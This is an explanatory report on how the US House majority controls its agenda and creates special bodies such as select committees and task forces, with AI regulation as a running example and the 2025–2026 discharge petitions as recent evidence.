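# Party control of the agenda and special bodies on emerging technology in the US House of Representatives

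## What kinds of special bodies can the House use to study a new technology?

The United States House of Representatives has 435 voting members. The party with more than half of those seats, called the majority party, controls most of what the chamber does. Its votes elect the Speaker, who presides over the House, and its members chair every committee. The majority leadership (the Speaker, the majority leader and their team) sets the schedule of votes. Members serve two-year terms, and each term is one Congress. The 119th Congress began in January 2025, and the 120th begins on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over the majority from Republicans.

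The majority leadership also largely decides whether the House sets up a special body for a subject that cuts across its ordinary committees. Atomic energy, space, cybersecurity, competition with China and, since 2024, artificial intelligence have all had one. The powers of these bodies have varied widely. A few could write a bill and send it to the House, and some could force witnesses to testify, but most could only publish advice and rely on others with more power to act on it.

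### The route of a bill

After a member introduces a bill, the Speaker, advised by the House's nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers it to every committee whose subjects it touches. If several committees receive it, each works on its own part, and one normally takes the lead as the primary committee. Most bills go no further because committees receive far more than they can pursue, and each committee's chair picks the ones that get attention, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. The chair may hold a hearing on a chosen bill with invited witnesses and then a markup, a meeting at which members vote on changes to the text. If a majority of the committee agrees, it reports the bill, sending it to the full House with a recommendation.

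A reported bill still isn't guaranteed a vote. The majority leadership decides whether to bring it up. It can use a fast procedure, which requires two-thirds of the members voting to pass the bill, or terms the Rules Committee writes for that bill, which allow a simple majority to pass it. The Senate must then agree to the same text, and ending debate there usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill that hasn't completed this process when the Congress ends dies, and its supporters have to start again.

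New technologies fit poorly into the House's committee system. Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* assigns subjects to committees, mostly by industry or government department. Armed Services covers military research and development, and Agriculture covers commodity exchanges, the dairy industry and entomology. A technology that soldiers, banks and farmers all use falls under several committees, each of which handles part of it. In March 2026, for example, the Financial Services Committee reported a resolution on oversight of AI in finance and housing, which the Congressional Record's *Committees of the House* index lists under that committee alone.

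Until 1975 the Speaker had to send each bill to a single committee. The House then changed its rules to let several committees share a bill, which protected each committee's claim but often left no one in charge of the whole bill. When Republicans introduced the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, the Speaker referred it to 12 existing committees. Representative John Murphy, arguing in 1975 for a select committee on offshore oil and gas, counted "at least six and perhaps even more" committees with a claim to the subject.

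When a subject is scattered across committees, the House can create a special body to study it. The House has also moved subjects into new or existing permanent committees, and sometimes it has left them scattered, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) recounted when the House was reorganizing around homeland security. The advantage of a temporary committee is that one chair gets the whole subject and the Speaker picks the members. The Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority*, which reviews four such committees, notes that this may also make them more responsive to the majority leadership than permanent committees are. It adds that a special committee intrudes on the permanent ones, which can then oppose its work, weaken it or ignore it.

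### Two powers, seven kinds of body

The two most important powers to compare in these bodies are legislative authority and subpoena power. Legislative authority is the power to receive bills, amend them and report them to the House. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* distinguishes it from oversight, the power to review a subject through hearings and investigations. Subpoena power is the power to compel testimony or documents. A body without it depends on voluntary cooperation, which may be enough to study a technology whose makers want to be heard but is much less likely to be enough for an inquiry into something that went wrong.

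The 20 standing committees, the permanent ones in Rule X, have both powers. Each party nominates its own members and the House elects them by resolution, normally without objection. After each election, the two parties' leaders negotiate committee sizes so that each party's share of seats roughly matches its share of the House. The Ethics Committee is an exception, with its ten seats split evenly between the parties. The Committee on House Administration draws up an expense resolution to fund the committees, and the House adopts it.

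A select committee is usually temporary, and the House creates it by a simple resolution, which doesn't need approval from the Senate or the president. The Speaker appoints the members. By custom the minority leader proposes the minority's members, but the Speaker can refuse them, as Speaker Kevin McCarthy did in 2023 with some of the Democrats proposed for the Intelligence Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025). The House created more than 40 select committees between 1946 and 2017, according to House Practice's *Select Committees* (2017), part of the chamber's procedural manual. It uses them mainly for investigations. Most of those set up to study a problem with a view to legislation could recommend a bill but not report one, according to the manual's text in Budget Counsel's *Rules of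 the House*.

Legislative authority itself comes in degrees, and the four temporary committees that had it between 1974 and 2009 show how much depends on the fine print:

- The offshore oil committee of 1975 took over one named bill and worked on it independently of the standing committees, though nearly all of its members came from three of them.
- In 1977 the House split President Carter's energy plan among five standing committees with a deadline of 13 July. A select committee then assembled the pieces. It could not rewrite what the standing committees had reported, only recommend amendments for the House to vote on.
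- The 2002 homeland security committee had more control. The standing committees sent it recommendations, and nine party leaders, five Republicans and four Democrats, settled the text that went to the House.
- Its successor in 2003 worked much like a standing committee, with the important difference that the Speaker chose which bills to send it. He sent seven.

Resources varied just as widely. The House authorized about $1.2 million over two Congresses for the offshore oil committee and nearly $11 million over one Congress for the 2003 homeland security committee. The 2002 committee did its work in about two weeks with no separate budget.

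Joint committees have members from both chambers. The current four are the Joint Economic Committee and the joint committees on Taxation, Printing, and the Library. Statutes establish them and set their make-up. The Joint Economic Committee, for example, has ten members from each chamber, six from the majority and four from the minority. Joint committees normally cannot report legislation, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions About Committees*. The main exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress abolished in 1977.

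The remaining kinds are outside the committee system. In a leadership task force, such as the bipartisan AI task force of 2024, party leaders appoint members without a House vote to study a subject and make recommendations. It is quick to set up, but because no House resolution authorizes it, it cannot report a bill or compel anyone to cooperate. A party commission is a policy group that one party creates for its own members, like the current House Democratic commission on AI. It can help the party decide what it wants, which matters most if the party is about to win the majority.

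Informal caucuses are even looser. Members who share an interest can form one themselves, and hundreds exist in a typical Congress, many of them called "working groups" or "task forces", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023). The House funded staff and offices for some caucuses until 1995, but caucuses now rely on their members and those members' own aides.

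A statutory commission is the slowest of the seven to create because it requires a law, which must pass the Senate and normally needs the president's signature. But it can bring in outside experts and work somewhat independently of both parties. These commissions study a policy problem, such as synthetic opioid trafficking, or investigate an event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then send Congress their recommendations. Their powers depend on the statute and are often "quite different from one another", according to Straus and Shanton (2026), who catalog the commissions Congress has created since 1989. Where spending figures exist, the Congressional Research Service found totals from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $13 million per commission, much of it spent on staff and consultants.

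The table gives the usual case for each kind.

| Body | Who creates it | Who appoints members | Party balance | Budget and staff | Subpoena power | Legislative authority | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | The House, in its rules | The House elects them on party nominations | Roughly that of the House | Own budget and staff | Yes | Yes | Permanent |
| Select committee | The House, by resolution | The Speaker; the minority leader proposes names | Usually close to that of the House | House funds; own or borrowed staff | If the House grants it | Rarely | On a set date or with the Congress, unless the House renews it |
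| Joint committee | Congress, usually by law | Leaders in each chamber | Fixed in the law | Varies | Varies | Normally no | When Congress changes the law |
| Leadership task force | Party leaders | Party leaders | Leaders' choice; can be even | None of its own | No | No | When leaders choose, or with the Congress |
| Party commission | One party | That party's leaders | One party only | Party and members' staff | No | No | When the party chooses |
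| Statutory commission | Congress, by law | As the law provides, often leaders of both parties | Fixed in the law | Federal money; own staff | Only if the law grants it | No | On a date in the law, often soon after its report |
| Informal caucus | Interested members | Members join | Any | None of its own | No | No | With the Congress, unless members renew it |

### Why the name does not settle the powers

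In July 2024 the House created a body that was called a task force but fits the select committee row of that table. On 23 July, ten days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced a joint inquiry with seven Republicans and six Democrats (Office of the Speaker, *Speaker Johnson and Leader Jeffries Announce Bipartisan Task Force*, 2024). Unlike an ordinary leadership task force, it went to a House vote the next day, and the House approved it 416 to 0 (Task Force on the Attempted Assassination of Donald J. Trump, *About the Task Force*).

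The House's vote to adopt *H. Res. 1367* (2024) gave the task force the authorities of a standing committee, with some listed exceptions, and made it count as a committee "for all purposes of law or rule". Its chair could issue subpoenas and order sworn depositions after consulting the senior Democrat, but did not need that member's consent. The House paid its expenses and let it borrow staff from committees and federal agencies. Other House committees had seven days to hand over their records on the shooting. Its assignment was limited to investigating and reporting by 13 December 2024, with any recommendations for legislation, and it was to close ten days after filing that report. The House gave it no bill to work on, so its recommendations would have to go through the standing committees.

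"Task force" can also mean a part of a standing committee. Under Rule X, a committee's task force counts as a subcommittee for the limits on members' assignments once it has existed for more than six months in a Congress. Subcommittees cannot report bills to the House, so a task force of this kind would have to go through its parent committee.

The name "select committee" doesn't reliably indicate a panel's size, powers or lifespan either. The two homeland security committees of 2002 and 2003 had the same name, but the first was a panel of nine party leaders with one bill to finish, and the second had 50 members and a continuing remit. The 1977 energy committee could report legislation, while the later Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming had only oversight powers. Select committees aren't always temporary, since the House has a Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence,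 which it sets up again in its rules for each new Congress. *Deschler's Precedents*, the House's compilation of its past practice, therefore lists the resolution that created each select committee and whether the committee had subpoena power and legislative authority.

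## How does the majority party control what the House votes on?

Most bills in the House die without a vote, and the majority party largely chooses which ones get one. Political scientists call this power agenda control, which is negative when it keeps a proposal from reaching a vote and positive when it gets a proposal to the floor and passed. The majority party has five main tools, listed below in roughly the order they affect a bill. The main way around them is the discharge petition, which succeeded more often in 2025 and 2026 than in any earlier Congress.

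### Five places to stop a bill

The Speaker first decides which committees receive a bill. The parliamentarian's reading of the rules settles most referrals, so the Speaker has less discretion here than the leadership has later in the process. But the Speaker can give secondary committees a deadline, after which the bill moves on without them. Without a deadline, each extra committee adds another chair who can stall the bill. Sponsors draft bills with referral in mind. An AI bill that amends consumer protection law will probably go first to Energy and Commerce, and one that amends the criminal code will go to Judiciary.

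A committee chair can also kill a bill by never calling a vote on it, as The Spokesman-Review explained in an article on the House's forced votes. Each party's steering committee, where the party's leaders have a lot of influence, nominates the chairs, so a chair who defies the leadership risks losing the post. The leadership in turn protects the chairs. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that when members ask him to move a bill, he first tells them, "Go talk to the chairman," according to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026). Chairs have many AI bills to choose from, since members of the two chambers had introduced dozens by September 2026, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

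A major bill that gets through committee usually goes to the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the 13 seats, a much wider margin than it has in the House as a whole. The committee writes a special rule, a resolution that brings the bill to the floor, sets the time for debate and determines which amendments members may offer. The House must adopt the special rule by a simple majority before it can take up the bill. An open rule allows any relevant amendment, a structured rule allows only those the committee has picked, and a closed rule allows none.

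The House Rules Committee now usually issues closed rules. *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025), by the committee's Democratic staff, is a partisan attack on Speaker Mike Johnson, but its counts come from the public record. In 2025, 84% of the rules the committee issued were closed. The committee didn't invite amendments to 85% of the measures it considered. During Johnson's speakership, it blocked 89% of the amendments submitted by Democrats, 54% of those submitted by Republicans and 64% of the bipartisan ones. When Democrats ran the House from 2019 to 2022, they allowed votes on nearly half of the amendments submitted. The staff concede that closed rules are not bad in themselves and that both parties use them.

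The vote on a special rule is also when a slim majority is most vulnerable. Members of the minority nearly always vote against the rule, so a few dissenters in the majority can defeat it and keep the bill off the floor. Before 2023, no rule had failed for more than 20 years. Nine failed between June 2023 and July 2025, by the Democratic staff's count, and on others the leadership won over its own members with concessions during the vote. The leadership therefore needs almost its whole party to advance a bill, while nine votes on the Rules Committee are enough to block one.

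The majority leader's schedule determines whether and when a bill comes up, and whether the House meets at all. Johnson canceled 35 voting days in 2025, according to the Democratic staff. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported that the House went home in September 2026 until after the midterm elections despite growing calls to act on AI, including letters asking for votes. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that the House's business that week included a bill to shield residents from the costs of data centers, but that no vote on AI regulation was expected.

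The House can pass widely supported bills quickly through a motion to suspend the rules, which bypasses the Rules Committee. The House debates the bill for 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments. Passage requires two-thirds of the members voting, or 290 if all 435 vote. A majority party with 219 seats would then need at least 71 votes from the other party, so suspension doesn't work for a party-line bill. The minority can't use the motion to force a vote, because the Speaker decides whom to recognize for it, and even a bill that 400 members support can wait indefinitely if the leadership doesn't want it to pass.

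### The discharge petition, step by step

A majority of the House can take a bill away from the committee that holds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023) describes this as generally the only way to get a vote without the cooperation of the committee, the majority leadership or the Rules Committee. The steps are slow by design:

1. A committee must have held the bill for at least 30 legislative days without reporting it. A legislative day runs from one adjournment of the House to the next, so days in recess don't count. In a new Congress the clock doesn't start until the House has appointed the committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*.
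2. Any member may then file a discharge petition with the Clerk, the officer who keeps the House's records. Each bill can have only one.
3. Members sign it in the chamber while the House is in session. The Clerk publishes the names daily. Signers can change their minds until the petition reaches 218 names, when the list freezes.
4. The petition waits on a calendar for seven more legislative days.
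5. Any signer can then announce that they will offer the motion to discharge, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days.
6. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes. If a simple majority agrees, a signer can move to take up the bill immediately.

After the 218th signature, the Speaker can stall for up to nine legislative days, and a recess makes the wait longer. The advocacy group No Labels notes in *Why discharge petitions are gaining traction in today's House* that a petition on health insurance subsidies completed in December 2025 had to wait until January because the House had left for the holidays. The House also can't take up a discharge motion in the last six days of a session.

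Most successful petitions now target a special rule for the bill rather than the bill itself. The sponsors write the rule, wait seven legislative days and then petition to take it away from the Rules Committee. This lets them set the terms of debate, and the committee holding the bill can't defeat the petition by suddenly reporting it. The bill must still have waited its 30 days, but members shorten that wait by using placeholder bills. A member introduces one early and lets it age, and when an urgent subject comes up, the special rule replaces its text with the text the petitioners want. The list of petitions kept by the Clerk of the House includes one from Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, on a placeholder bill "to advance policy priorities that will break the gridlock."

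The leadership can counter a discharge petition by having the Rules Committee report its own special rule, which brings up the bill or an alternative on the leadership's terms. In 2018 a petition on immigration got 216 signatures, two short of the number needed. The Rules Committee then brought the same bill to the floor under its own rule, and the House defeated it. The leadership can also pressure individual signers, whose names have been public since 1993.

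### Forced votes in 2025 and 2026

Until recently the procedure almost never worked. Of the 563 petitions filed between 1931 and 2002, the House adopted 26, or 4.6%, according to figures Wolfensberger gave in *The Hill*. Between 1995 and early 2023 only two petitions reached 218 signatures, one on campaign finance in 2002 and one on the Export-Import Bank in 2015. Two more succeeded in 2024, and then at least nine in the 119th Congress:

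| Subject | Reached 218 | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy voting for new parents in the House | March 2025 | None; set aside after a deal |
| Release of the Epstein files | November 2025 | 427–1 |
| Bargaining rights for federal workers | November 2025 | 231–195 |
| Health insurance tax credits | December 2025 | 230–196 |
| Protected status for Haitians | March 2026 | 224–204 |
| Aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia | May 2026 | 226–195 |
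| Deadlines for first union contracts | May 2026 | 230–193 |
| Pay for combat-injured veterans | September 2026 | 392–18 |
| Second Epstein files bill | November 2026 | 419–4 |

By June 2026, the Washington Examiner had counted eight successful discharge petitions out of 23 filed, while CBS News counted seven in *House passes pro-union bill after 20 Republicans defy party* (2026). Either total is a record for a single Congress.

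Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, filed the most dramatic of these petitions on 2 September 2025, to make the Justice Department release its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. He used a placeholder bill "to advance responsible policies." Every Democrat signed, along with Massie and three other Republicans: Marjorie Taylor Greene, Lauren Boebert and Nancy Mace. The timing of the 218th signature depended on the House schedule. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, won a special election on 23 September, but Johnson didn't swear her in until 12 November, after a long stretch in which the House held no votes. She signed that day. President Trump had opposed the bill but then endorsed it, and on 18 November the House passed it with one vote against. The Senate agreed, and Trump signed it the next day.

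Signatures on the second Epstein petition split similarly. All 214 Democrats and four Republicans signed it, and all four Republicans were leaving Congress, according to ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026). The leadership then brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, avoiding the longer discharge procedure, according to ABC News' *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill* (2026).

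Slim margins explain much of this surge, since a petition needed only four or five dissenters to succeed. Frustration with closed rules probably added to it. Four Republicans signed the health insurance petition only after the Rules Committee had blocked every Republican amendment on the subject, according to the Democratic staff. But dissent looks risky. Of the four Republicans who signed the first Epstein petition, only Boebert will still be in the House in 2027. Massie lost his primary to a Trump-backed challenger, Greene resigned amid a feud with Trump, and Mace ran for governor and lost. Not all of these departures were punishment for signing, but they may still discourage other Republicans from doing so.

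The leadership could also use its other tools against a successful petition. In 2025 Johnson struck a deal with Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, that ended her petition on proxy voting for new parents. The veterans' petition reached 218 signatures the day before the House left for the midterms, which pushed the vote to November, as Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) had predicted. The House then passed the bill and, that same week, a second bill on the same issue, which many veterans opposed because they feared for future benefits, according to News From The States' *Veterans Day US House vote on contentious bill incenses vets* (2026).

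Forcing a House vote on a bill also does not make it law. By June 2026 the House had passed six of the bills, but only the first Epstein bill had become law. The others still needed approval from the Senate and from a president who opposed several of them. The two petitions of 2024, on Social Security benefits and disaster tax relief, did both lead to laws, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). Johnson and Scalise have talked about making petitions harder to complete. The House adopts its rules anew every two years, so that decision now passes to the Democrats, who have benefited from petitions for the past two years.

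### The party as a cartel

In the standard account of what these tools are for, *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins treat the majority party as a cartel. Its members give the important offices to colleagues who, in return, keep any bill that most of the party opposes from reaching the floor. They do this to protect the party's reputation, which helps all of them at the next election. Shor and Kistner (2008) compare the arrangement to Thomas Hobbes's state, whose subjects accept a powerful sovereign because they want the peace it brings.

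On this account, the majority party's control rests on negative agenda control, the power to block bills. Members may disagree about how much help their leaders should have in passing bills, but they all gain when leaders block bills that would embarrass the party. Cox and McCubbins date the system to the 1890s. Before then, the minority could obstruct business almost at will, so in practice both parties had a veto. Speaker Thomas Reed's rules, which the House adopted in 1890 and restored in 1894, ended the minority's veto.

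Their main evidence is the roll rate. A party is rolled when a bill passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. If the majority party's leaders can block whatever their party dislikes, the party should almost never be rolled. Cox and McCubbins found that the majority's roll rate on final votes was a low single-digit percentage in almost every Congress since 1877. The minority's was many times higher, typically a quarter of bills or more. They also found that in a typical Congress after Reed's rules took hold, more than 80% of the bills that reached a final vote would have moved policy toward the median member of the majority party, according to a passage quoted in Adam Brown's online notes on the book.

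In a simple model, each House member has a position on a left-right scale and prefers policies closer to it. The median member of the House is at 0 and the majority party's median member is at 0.4. If a bill reaches the floor and members can amend it freely, it ends up at 0, because a majority will vote to move any other proposal toward the House median. The majority party's leaders know this before they decide whether to schedule the bill.

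Suppose existing policy is at 0.6. The majority party's median member, at 0.4, is 0.2 away from it and would be 0.4 away from the new policy at 0. That member prefers no bill, so the leaders schedule none, although most of the House would vote for the change. The same holds for any existing policy between 0 and 0.8. At 0.8 the two distances are equal, and above 0.8 that member also prefers 0. In general, if the House median is F and the majority party's median is M, the protected zone runs from F to 2M − F, so it widens as the majority party moves away from the House median.

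The minority party has no such zone. If its median member is at −0.5 and existing policy is at −0.3, a bill moving policy to 0 pleases the majority party and passes, even though most of the minority votes against it. This is called a roll, and a minority with its median at −0.5 suffers one whenever existing policy lies between −1 and 0.

A closed rule also gives the majority party positive control. With existing policy at −0.3, its leaders can offer a bill at just under 0.3 and forbid amendments. The bill is slightly closer to the House median member's position than existing policy is, so the median member votes yes, and the majority party gets a policy well to the right of what an open vote would have produced.

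The model also predicts who might sign a discharge petition. If existing policy is at 0.6 and the petition would bring a vote on moving it to 0, everyone to the left of 0.3 gains from the change, including some members of the majority party. To keep those members from signing, the leadership has to make the penalty for dissent outweigh their gain from the new policy.

Five of the bills forced to the floor in 2025 and 2026 fit this well. Each passed although most Republicans voted against it, an outcome known as a roll, which the leadership had tried to prevent. The Epstein and veterans' bills don't fit, because the leadership had held them back but nearly every Republican voted for them once they reached the floor. In the first Epstein case the obstacle seems to have been the president's opposition, which a model of members' own policy preferences leaves out. Some members were probably also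 happy for the leadership to block a bill they would never have dared to vote against.

### How much of this is the party?

The low roll rate may be weaker evidence of majority party control than it seems. According to *Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, the rates Cox and McCubbins observed are about what chance alone would produce. A majority party can also benefit from arranging a roll, so a roll isn't necessarily a failure of control. For instance, its leaders might let a necessary spending bill pass on the other party's votes so that most of their own members can vote no and tell their voters they did.

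Evidence from the states partly answers this objection, because some legislatures changed their agenda rules while their membership stayed much the same. In 1988, for example, Colorado's voters took away legislative leaders' power to keep bills from getting a vote. Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins compared votes with and without such controls in *Party Power or Preferences?*. With the controls, the majority party was rolled less often and the minority more often, though Brown's notes on the study call the effects less than massive. This is better evidence than a low roll rate on its own, because the comparison holds the legislators' views roughly constant.

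The electoral part of the theory has less support. Under the theory, leaders block bills because doing so helps members win, but the appendix to *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House* reports no direct effect of agenda control on how majority members fare in elections. Blocking bills had no robust effect in any of the models tested. Leaders may still believe that it helps, and that would be enough to motivate them.

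Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) leaves parties out. In his account, policy is hard to change because a bill needs more than a bare majority. It must win over the senator whose vote would end a filibuster (an attempt to block a bill by prolonging debate) and then either the president or two-thirds of each chamber. Policies that lie between the positions of these pivotal politicians are stuck whichever party runs the House. Krehbiel argues that members of a party vote together mostly because they agree.

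The two theories make different predictions about some policies on the same line. Suppose that both chambers have the same distribution of members and that the president is far to the right. The senator who can sustain a filibuster against a move to the right is at −0.2, and the member whose vote completes a two-thirds override of a veto is at 0.3. Under Krehbiel's theory, policies between −0.2 and 0.3 can't move. A policy at 0.5 can move, because the member at 0.3 would accept a bill anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. But the majority party's median member, at 0.4, much prefers 0.5 to 0.1, so Cox and McCubbins predict that the bill never comes up. The predictions differ for every policy from 0.3 to 0.8.

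In practice nobody can measure exactly where existing policy lies on such a line, so scholars have argued over indirect signs like roll rates. The recent discharge petitions are unusually direct evidence of party power, because bills with majority support in the House sat in committee until 218 members forced them out. In a House without party power, members wouldn't have had to do that. Krehbiel's theory, however, better explains why most of these bills then stalled in the Senate, even though the House majority party had lost control of them.

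John Aldrich and David Rohde take a position between the two, which they call conditional party government. Members give their leaders strong powers when the party is united and far from the other party on policy, and take powers back when it isn't. This fits the history of the Speaker's office better than a fixed cartel does. Committee chairs dominated a divided Democratic majority in the mid-20th century, and leaders gained power from the 1970s on as each party became more ideologically uniform. Both sides expect a united majority party to pass its program. They disagree mostly about negative control, because Cox and McCubbins expect even a divided majority to block what most of its members oppose.

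Positive control fails when a bill loses despite the support of most of the majority party. *From Rolls to Disappointments* calls these cases disappointments, and roll rates don't capture them. A majority with few seats to spare is prone to them, as it is to failed special rules.

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee compared the parties' announced priorities since the 1980s with the laws that followed. Majority parties often failed to enact their priorities, and stronger leadership and greater polarization hadn't made them more successful. Most laws, including major ones, still passed with substantial support from both parties. This limits what to expect from a House majority, but it doesn't refute Cox and McCubbins, because Curry and Lee studied what became law and negative agenda control shows up mainly in bills that never got a vote. The majority party can decide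 which bills have a chance, while the bills that become law are mostly ones the other party can accept.

### Why AI doesn't fit on one line

All of these models work best when members' views line up from left to right, as they do on taxes. AI policy involves at least two questions: whether federal law should displace state AI laws (preemption), and how strictly the federal government should regulate the safety of advanced systems. A member's party doesn't determine their position on either. Some Republicans want a single national rule for the industry while others defend their states' right to regulate, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from the Republicans' budget bill. Some Democrats would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules, while others would reject it on any terms. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a House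 bill that would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

With two questions the House may have no median position at all. Imagine that it splits into three equal groups, each drawn from both parties, and that they rank three options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
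|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the least regulation | Preemption alone | No federal law | Preemption with safety standards |
| Wants one national rule | Preemption with safety standards | Preemption alone | No federal law |
| Defends state laws | No federal law | Preemption with safety standards | Preemption alone |

Two of the three groups prefer preemption alone to no law, two prefer preemption with safety standards to preemption alone, and two prefer no law to preemption with safety standards. Whichever option the House chooses, a majority would prefer one of the other two.

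The outcome then depends on procedure. If the Rules Committee sends a preemption-only bill to the floor under a closed rule, it passes. If the committee allows an amendment adding safety standards, the House adopts the amendment but rejects the amended bill, and no law passes. Members who want one national rule could save the bill by voting down the amendment, but they would have to explain to their voters why they opposed safety standards.

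When members are split, leaders who have a clear goal gain power, but leaders whose own party is divided have good reason not to hold the vote. Aldrich and Rohde's condition fails when the majority party disagrees internally, so its members are unlikely to let the leadership force a position on them. Cox and McCubbins argue that a bill that splits the party in half is the kind its leaders most want to keep off the floor. A discharge petition is hard to use because 218 members have to agree on one text, and on AI those who want a vote often want different bills.

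## Who decides whether a special body is created, and why do majorities close them?

When a subject splits the majority party, the party's leaders can set up a body to study it instead of holding a vote. The Speaker can create some of these bodies alone, while others require a majority vote of the House or a law, and most are easier to close than to create.

### Whose consent it takes

The Speaker, as party leader, can form a leadership task force alone. Aides to its members generally do the staff work, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (Oleszek 1999). The minority party can form its own. During their four decades in the minority before 1995, Republicans used task forces to hold hearings and write alternatives to Democratic policies, and in 1965 produced a white paper on Vietnam.

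Creating a select committee requires a majority vote of the House. The minority may well vote against it, so the Speaker often has to find the votes within the majority party, including from chairs of standing committees that could lose influence to the new body. If enough majority members object, they can block the resolution or insist on conditions. A body created by law also needs approval from the Senate and normally the president, and a permanent agency needs funding from Congress every year.

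A select committee usually expires at the end of a Congress, so a new majority can close it by not renewing it. An agency's legal authority lasts until Congress repeals it, but the majority can leave the agency out of the annual spending bill. Its defenders then have to win votes in both chambers to restore its funding.

### Why leaders want special bodies

The public case for select committees has changed little. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 4*, supporters usually argued that the subject was urgent, that Congress needed a full inquiry before it could legislate, and that no single standing committee could examine all of it. They also said a select committee could inform the House without intruding on the standing committees' rights over legislation. In 1950, for example, the House set up a seven-member committee on pesticides and other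 chemicals in food, with subpoena power but no legislative authority. The committee worked for two and a half years, and the House added cosmetics to its assignment during that time.

Disputes between standing committees are another reason for creating special bodies. The Congressional Research Service found that supporters of all four select committees that could report bills between 1974 and 2009 gave such disputes as their main reason. Task forces can also draw on members who know a subject but don't sit on the committee responsible for it. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker from 1995 to 1999, wrote that the House needed ways to "get people with competence in a room together to solve problems."

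Party leaders also use special bodies to show voters and party members that they care about a subject. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced a climate committee in 2007, she said she wanted to "raise the visibility" of the issue as well as gather information (Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Announces the Creation of Select Committee on Energy Independence*, 2007). Gingrich formed a California task force of all 25 Republicans in the state's delegation, partly because the state mattered so much in elections.

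Leaders rarely admit that they want to share blame or delay a decision, so the evidence for those motives is weaker. In 1985 the Senate attached a deficit reduction plan to a bill raising the federal debt limit, which left House Democrats with an awkward choice. Speaker Thomas "Tip" O'Neill appointed a task force to write the party's alternative. Unlike a single chair, a group can spread responsibility for an unpopular plan, although O'Neill may simply have wanted a plan his party would support.

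When Pelosi was planning a second climate committee in 2018, Stephen Brown, a consultant who had worked as a House Democratic aide and as an oil refining lobbyist, accused the leadership of playing for time. He said it wanted no climate legislation and found it "much safer to talk about it ad nauseam" (Bravender 2018, *Pelosi's first band of climate 'misfits'*). But Democrats also faced a Republican Senate and president who would have blocked a major climate bill, so it's hard to tell whether they were avoiding a decision or preparing for a better moment.

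O'Neill, who was Speaker from 1977 to 1987, also used task forces to win votes. He would appoint a group of members to get a particular bill passed, which gave more members a stake in the bill and taught junior members to work with the party. The political scientist Barbara Sinclair called this strategy "leadership by inclusion" in *The Speaker's Task Force in the Post-Reform House of Representatives*. From 1977 to 1979 the leadership formed task forces on 14 major, controversial issues. All 14 bills passed with most Democrats in favor, according to *The Socialization To Partisan Legislative Behavior*, a later study that builds on Sinclair's work. Sinclair also found that task force members supported the party more than other Democrats did. The task forces may not have caused this, since leaders could choose loyal members and bills they thought they could pass.

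### Why committee chairs resist

A task force takes little away from a committee when it rounds up votes for the committee's bill, but when it writes the bill, it takes away most of the chair's power, including control over the bill's timing and content. Chairs may also lose publicity and the attention of lobbyists, who have to learn how the new group works.

In the 1960s, when chairs still dominated the House, Speaker John McCormack told new members to "bow from the waist" when they passed one. Democratic chairs lost power to party leaders in the 1970s, but they still resisted when those leaders used task forces more often. In 1991 four chairs complained publicly and called a meeting of the others. "This task force disease has become contagious," said Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee. House Democrats then adopted a party rule that gave the committees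 of jurisdiction at least five legislative days to review and report on any measure that a party task force developed.

Gingrich was much less deferential after Republicans won the House in 1994. Task forces had devised the party's campaign platform, the Contract With America, and he then used them to bypass the standing committees. One count in late 1995 found 35 task forces in the House, according to the Brookings Institution. An eight-member "design group" under Gingrich drafted the party's plan for Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, over the objections of two committee chairs. One of them, Tom Bliley of the Commerce Committee, said the bill "right from the start, was written in the speaker's office." The House passed the plan as part of a larger budget bill, which President Bill Clinton vetoed.

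Gingrich could do this because ordinary Republican members were willing to give their leaders more power. That didn't last long. By March 1996 one of his aides said the leadership had become "more sophisticated" and knew better how to use the committees. Published reports show only nine leadership task forces in Gingrich's last two years as Speaker, and his successor, Dennis Hastert, generally gave policymaking back to the committees. A Brookings critique argued that Republicans had overcorrected for a system that deferred too much to committees, and recommended using special committees only once or twice a session.

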